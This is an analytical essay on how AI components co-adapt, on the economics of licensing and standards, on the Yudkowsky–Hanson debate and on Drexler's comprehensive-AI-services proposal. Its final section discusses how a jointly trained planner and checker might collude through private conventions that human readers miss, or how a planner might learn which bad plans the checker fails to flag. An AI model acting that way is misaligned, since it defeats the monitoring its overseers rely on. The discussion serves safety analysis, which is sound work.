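In at least some AI cases, the close fit between components is known to have come after one firm got access to another's weights, without either having to buy the other. Alibaba obtained Google's SigLIP 2 weights and then trained them with its own language model. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The encoder in Kimi K3, however, was trained from scratch inside that model, so no outside supplier ever had a finished version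 to sell.

These are only three cases, all from developers that publish weights or use published ones, and closed laboratories could behave differently. But if co-adaptation led firms to combine under one owner, one would expect firms to train components together under a contract, become dependent on each other, and then merge. None of the three cases followed that path. In all three, the developer had permission to train the weights, which a firm can get by owning, licensing or downloading them.

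### Licences, contracts and standards

A standard interface lets each supplier work alone, without needing permission. *Modularity in Technology, Organization, and Society* (Langlois, 1999) takes the conditions for this from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. Designers must publicly specify which modules the system has and what each does, how they connect and communicate, and how to test whether a module conforms and how well it performs. Everything else can stay hidden inside the modules.

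Text-based AI services largely meet the first two conditions but not the third. A new release may accept the same requests and return text in the same format but make different mistakes, and customers cannot rely on a general test to find out whether the change matters to them. Developers have not yet agreed even on how parts that exchange internal representations should communicate.

Designing a standard has a fixed cost, because its designers must first understand how the whole system works internally. Suppose that adapting to a replacement component costs 4 without a standard and 1 with it, and that designing the standard costs 30. Each replacement then saves 3, so the standard pays for itself after ten replacements, ignoring any loss of accuracy. A company that changes its encoder once a year would wait ten years, but 50 companies sharing the standard would recover the cost in their first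 round of upgrades. The companies would have to agree on a standard, however, and a supplier whose customers cannot easily leave may prefer not to.

The kind of change ahead also matters. The personal computer improved quickly because its basic structure changed slowly, and makers of processors, software and modems could each improve their own part. Langlois notes that this standard structure let the IBM PC overtake rivals that many people considered better. Ford's production system for the Model T was instead finely tuned as a whole. It produced cars in great numbers but adapted badly when the market changed in the 1920s.

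A standard adopted too early can also lock in a poor division of the system. If the industry had agreed five years ago on a format for passing image representations to language models, developers might now be defending that format against designs with no separate encoder.

*Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Langlois, 1988) distinguishes innovations that fit into an existing system from those that require changes throughout it. Container shipping was of the second kind because ships and port equipment had to change together, though ordinary trucks needed only small modifications. Such changes favour integration because an innovator may find it easier to direct its own staff than to persuade several independent firms to invest in something unfamiliar. Once the new system is established, other firms understand what it needs, and contracts become cheaper.

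On Langlois's account, an outside supplier can provide an encoder that improves while keeping its output format. But a new way of dividing pictures into tokens is easier to develop inside one organisation, because it requires changes to the encoder, the language model and the training data. The move towards single multimodal systems may therefore partly reflect how fast the designs are changing. Langlois called the theory a progress report, and it can fail here, since published weights let an outsider experiment with the whole system without having to persuade anyone else to cooperate.

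Where a standard is not practical, firms have other ways to avoid a merger:

- **Licensing weights.** This suits a supplier that can enforce limits on copying and a buyer with the skill to do its own training. The supplier gives up secrecy, but the buyer no longer has to renegotiate each time it wants to adapt the component.
- **Long contracts.** These suit firms that expect to deal with each other for many years. A contract can specify price, uptime and how long an old version stays available. It can't easily specify how good a future model will be, so reputation and the prospect of more business have to do part of the work, as they do for Toyota.
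- **Open weights.** These are cheapest for the buyer when one published model serves many purposes and the buyer can adapt it alone. The supplier may earn little directly, and it has no obligation to publish the next version.

Langlois also mentions joint ventures and part-ownership for cases where two firms must coordinate closely but neither has the skills to do the other's work.

### How companies buy AI now

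The market evidence concerns whole models, not their internal components, and much of it suggests that customers can easily switch between them. OpenRouter gives customers access to many suppliers' models through one interface. According to figures that US lawmakers have cited, Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than 30% of the weekly tokens that American companies used through it after early February 2026, and 46% at the peak. A shift this large would be hard to explain if changing models were usually expensive. However, these customers had chosen a service designed for switching, so they probably switch more readily than most.

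The most detailed account comes from a joint investigation by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs found that startups and large companies had widely adopted Chinese open-weight models because they were inexpensive, performed well and were easy to adapt. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

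IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Each had adapted models or built them into its own systems without legally integrating with the supplier.

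The report also warns of dependence. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises this as meaning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, those figures describe earlier Chinese technology, such as the Huawei equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. The foreword says that AI models can take months to replace once companies have adapted them and built them into other products. Finding these models may be harder than replacing them, since a company can rename a model and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin.

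DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others. The difference suggests that how hard a model is to replace depends more on what a company builds around it than on the model's origin. Prompts, tests and connected software could take six months to redo even if no two networks had been trained together, so the estimate does not measure co-adaptation.

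An open licence also protects a customer's access to future models less than its use of the models it already has. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would stop Airbnb from running the copies it already has under their existing licences. But if its customised models fell behind and no comparable open model was available, Airbnb would have to pay for access to newer models or adapt a different model family.

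AI agents may make it easier to combine services from different suppliers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, describe agents that find suitable services, send work to them and combine the results, tasks that customers used to do themselves. They expect services to become separate components where customers can easily check the output and pass on responsibility for it. A company might buy a separate service to extract figures from documents, but still rely on a single firm to sign the audit and answer for the result. The paper illustrates this theory without testing it, but the theory gives a reason for ownership integration that would remain even if every network were perfectly interchangeable.

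The same agents could create a new form of specificity. When an agent chooses between suppliers, a supplier may tailor its service to how that agent ranks and evaluates them. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the agent's owner can then demand better terms, because much of the supplier's effort would be wasted with another agent. The supplier would be exposed even if the two systems exchanged only text.

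## What does it mean for the proposal to build advanced AI as separate services?

In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Their answers depended partly on how easily AI systems could exchange knowledge and improvements. If exchange is easy, many systems should advance together, but if it isn't, one system could pull ahead because the others can't use what it learns.

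### The apple and the steam car

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same source code. Because they saw the same apple at the same time, they could match up that one concept and start building a common vocabulary. But this would take a special language designed for sharing knowledge, and far more work if the AIs had different architectures.

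Yudkowsky pointed out that a programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games but not a ready-made understanding of chess. It was easier to give a new program some examples and let it relearn everything, and cheaper computing would make this easier still. He made an exception for AIs of one family designed to exchange what they learn, and thought that superintelligent systems might eventually overcome the problem. He argued that the same barriers would keep improvements to one AI's code from spreading to others.

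Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge because people learn what works and popular designs benefit from being popular. Yudkowsky had cited the variety of designs at AI conferences, but Hanson thought visionaries always differ, whereas makers of commercial software try much harder to follow standards. He also expected AI to need a lot of accumulated content, so groups that shared it would beat loners who started from scratch. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence.

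Yudkowsky's argument therefore predicted that developers would share data and train each system from scratch, while Hanson's predicted common designs and a growing stock of shared content.

### Who was right?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, clearly sides with Hanson on this point. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden, local jump in one AI's ability.) The review notes that AI developers had settled on neural networks (mostly transformers), routinely reused encoders for new tasks, and could average the weights of two image generators fine-tuned from the same model.

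Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Another thought that exchanging knowledge between two language models was nearly impossible, except by training one on the other's output. A third cited successful merges of language models, but the reply was that these needed a common starting point and shared early training, which rules out most pairs of large models.

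The two sides were partly talking about different things. Hanson was right about architectures. Transformers now process text, pictures and speech, so an improvement to their design can spread widely.

Developers also share weights on a large scale, which also supports Hanson's view. Alibaba, for example, uses Google's SigLIP 2. But developers usually take a whole component and train it further. Combining what two separately trained networks have learned is much harder, and the best results so far come from experts that Shi, Morrison and their colleagues built on one starting model. Those experts fit Yudkowsky's exception for a family of AIs designed to share.

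Yudkowsky was right that separate training produces different internal codes, but he overestimated the difficulty of translating them. Moschella and colleagues connected text encoders using anchors, known examples that both networks represent, which work much like his apple. Jha and colleagues translated some text embeddings without any matching examples. Connecting the internal layers of language models has been less successful, since none of the hybrids that Chen and colleagues stitched together predicted text better than the smaller of the two original models. One commenter on the review suggested that few people join language models together partly because the models have learned from nearly the same text, so each can add little to the other.

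Finished services are easy to trade because they can use ordinary text as a common language. But Yudkowsky had also argued that an AI with humanlike skill at a job such as biology research could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only one such skill to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Many of today's services run on general models, so the products look more like what Yudkowsky described, even though they are traded in a market like Hanson's.

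Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson quite foresaw how language models would learn. Developers share data and repeat the learning, as Yudkowsky expected, but the data is an enormous stock of human writing, the kind of inheritance Hanson thought AI would need.

### How Drexler's services would fit together

Drexler's example of a system built from parts is a self-driving car with a conversational interface, which combines vision, planning and speech. He thinks it is misleading to start from an imaginary all-purpose system and ask how to divide it. Engineers could test a part separately and in many settings, then reuse it in other systems.

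The collection of services as a whole could still be general. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains that one of the services would create new services, either by training a new AI or by combining existing ones. If co-adaptation makes old parts hard to reuse, this service can still train new ones, so the collection stays general. But new services then cost more and rely less on parts with a long record of testing.

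Drexler also suggests matching tasks to services by representing both as vectors in one space and sending each task to a service whose vector is close to it. The directory of services would be an embedding index, but re-encoding it for a new model would be a small job because it would hold a few thousand services instead of billions of documents.

Drexler's proposal allows components to be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations. He expects developers to draw soft boundaries between them for efficiency, not to limit what any part knows. A module that translates chemistry textbooks, for example, would benefit from models trained on mathematics. Strong co-adaptation therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but it does put two of its aims, integration and reuse, in tension, because a more deeply integrated part is less likely to work unchanged in another system.

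### The objection from end-to-end training

Shah and others suggested to Drexler that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final result, tends to raise performance. If so, a single agent trained this way would outperform a collection of services, and competition would favour it.

Drexler replies that end-to-end training is a good way to build an individual service but an unpromising way to build everything. It is hard to say what single objective would teach a system to drive, hold witty conversations and do AI research well. Narrow training can also leave out knowledge that a broader component would have. For example, children rarely chase balls on roads but often do in playgrounds, so a general model of human behaviour may help a car more than further driving practice would.

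Language models have weakened the first part of this reply, because training on a single objective, predicting the next word, turned out to teach a great many skills. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), an essay written more than four years after the report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular uses. The report left readers picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

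Drexler has since accepted much of this. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thinks general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed. But he maintains that his basic account fits the present well, because companies adapt general models to focused roles through fine-tuning and instructions, and often combine several models in one product.

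A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* sees the trend differently, as a move towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may sell 20 separate services, each with its own name, price and instructions, that all run on the same weights. The services then share the model's faults, and an update to the model can change all 20 at once.

The comparisons of joint and separate training do not settle the original objection either, because joint training had little or no advantage when budgets were equal. They also tested only parts of a model, whereas the objection is about whole services working together on long tasks.

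Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, broadly agrees that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single AI does, but he worries that the services may then converge into something like one agent with its own goals. Drexler's account could then be wrong about the most dangerous years, even if it is right about the early ones. Joint training is one way the services could converge. If a developer trains a planner, a researcher and a negotiator together to maximise one company's profit, the training shapes all three towards that goal, even if each still has its own interface. Drexler also warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and asks for more study of how to avoid it.

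### Societies of specialist models

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose something close to Drexler's original picture. They want to replace one giant general model with a "society" of small ones, each superhuman in a single field. For each field, developers would first write down the concepts and their relations explicitly, for example in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and then generate training exercises from it. When a user asks a question, a broader model would divide it into smaller questions, send these to the specialists and combine the answers.

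Belova and colleagues argue that separate specialist services would use much less energy and could even run on a phone. They also expect the "lego-like" design to make validation easier. Part of their case is that scaling up general models brings diminishing returns and leaves them weak at reasoning outside fields such as mathematics and programming. This looks doubtful given how much general models have improved since, but the energy argument does not depend on it.

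The design seems to make models easy to replace, because they exchange questions and answers instead of activations. A developer could train the specialists separately and swap one for a better model in the same field. But the model that divides up the questions would work better if it learned what each specialist does well, and the obvious way to teach it would be to train the whole society together. Models that began as interchangeable could then adapt to one another, like those in the *TeamTR* experiment, without any change to their interfaces.

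### What replaceable parts do for safety

Much of the safety case for separate services depends on the boundaries between them, where engineers can record what one service sends to another, limit the information a service receives, or stop it from keeping a memory between tasks. Drexler notes that these controls can work even if nobody understands the network inside a service. They would mostly still work after services co-adapt, since a company can cut off a service's access to customer records however closely that service fits its partners.

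Joint training can make a service harder to replace. Suppose a company uses one AI to plan purchases and another to check the plans for fraud, and has trained the two together for a year. Engineers then find a serious flaw in the checker. A new checker accepts the same messages, so on a system diagram the old one looks easy to replace. But with the new checker, the share of orders the system completes correctly drops from 95% to 80% until the company has spent two weeks retraining (the figures are invented). The managers therefore have a reason to keep the flawed checker running for those two weeks, even though quick replacement matters most when a flaw is serious.

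The company could reduce this cost by keeping a spare checker already trained on the system's output, which helped the new component in *TeamTR*. Someone has to pay for that training before anything goes wrong, just as a publisher has to pay for standby presses before it needs them.

Joint training could also make a checker less independent of the system it checks. Drexler argues that AI systems are unlikely to collude in deceiving people if they are numerous and differ in their knowledge, histories and roles. Small groups with shared histories and objectives are a greater risk, and joint training gives its participants both. The Hanabi agents developed private conventions through public moves because this raised their score. A planner and a checker with a common score might similarly settle on messages containing information that a human reader would miss. This is an inference from a card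 game, but it is a reason to train the planner and the checker on different objectives.

Freezing the checker while the planner trains would not fully solve this, because the planner could still learn which bad plans the checker does not flag.

Testing parts separately also has limits. Errors can cancel out, as in network D, so certifying a component gives little evidence about a new system that contains it. Drexler's proposal includes tests of the whole system too, and a jointly trained system needs them just as much.

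Easy replacement is also not always safer. Drexler acknowledges that a wide supply of AI services would make it easier to build dangerous agents and help people who intend harm. A part that is easy to replace may also be easy to remove. Morrison and colleagues gave their model a separate expert for safety, and someone running their own copy could presumably leave it out. If safe behaviour were closely tied to the model's other abilities, removing it might damage the rest of the model more.
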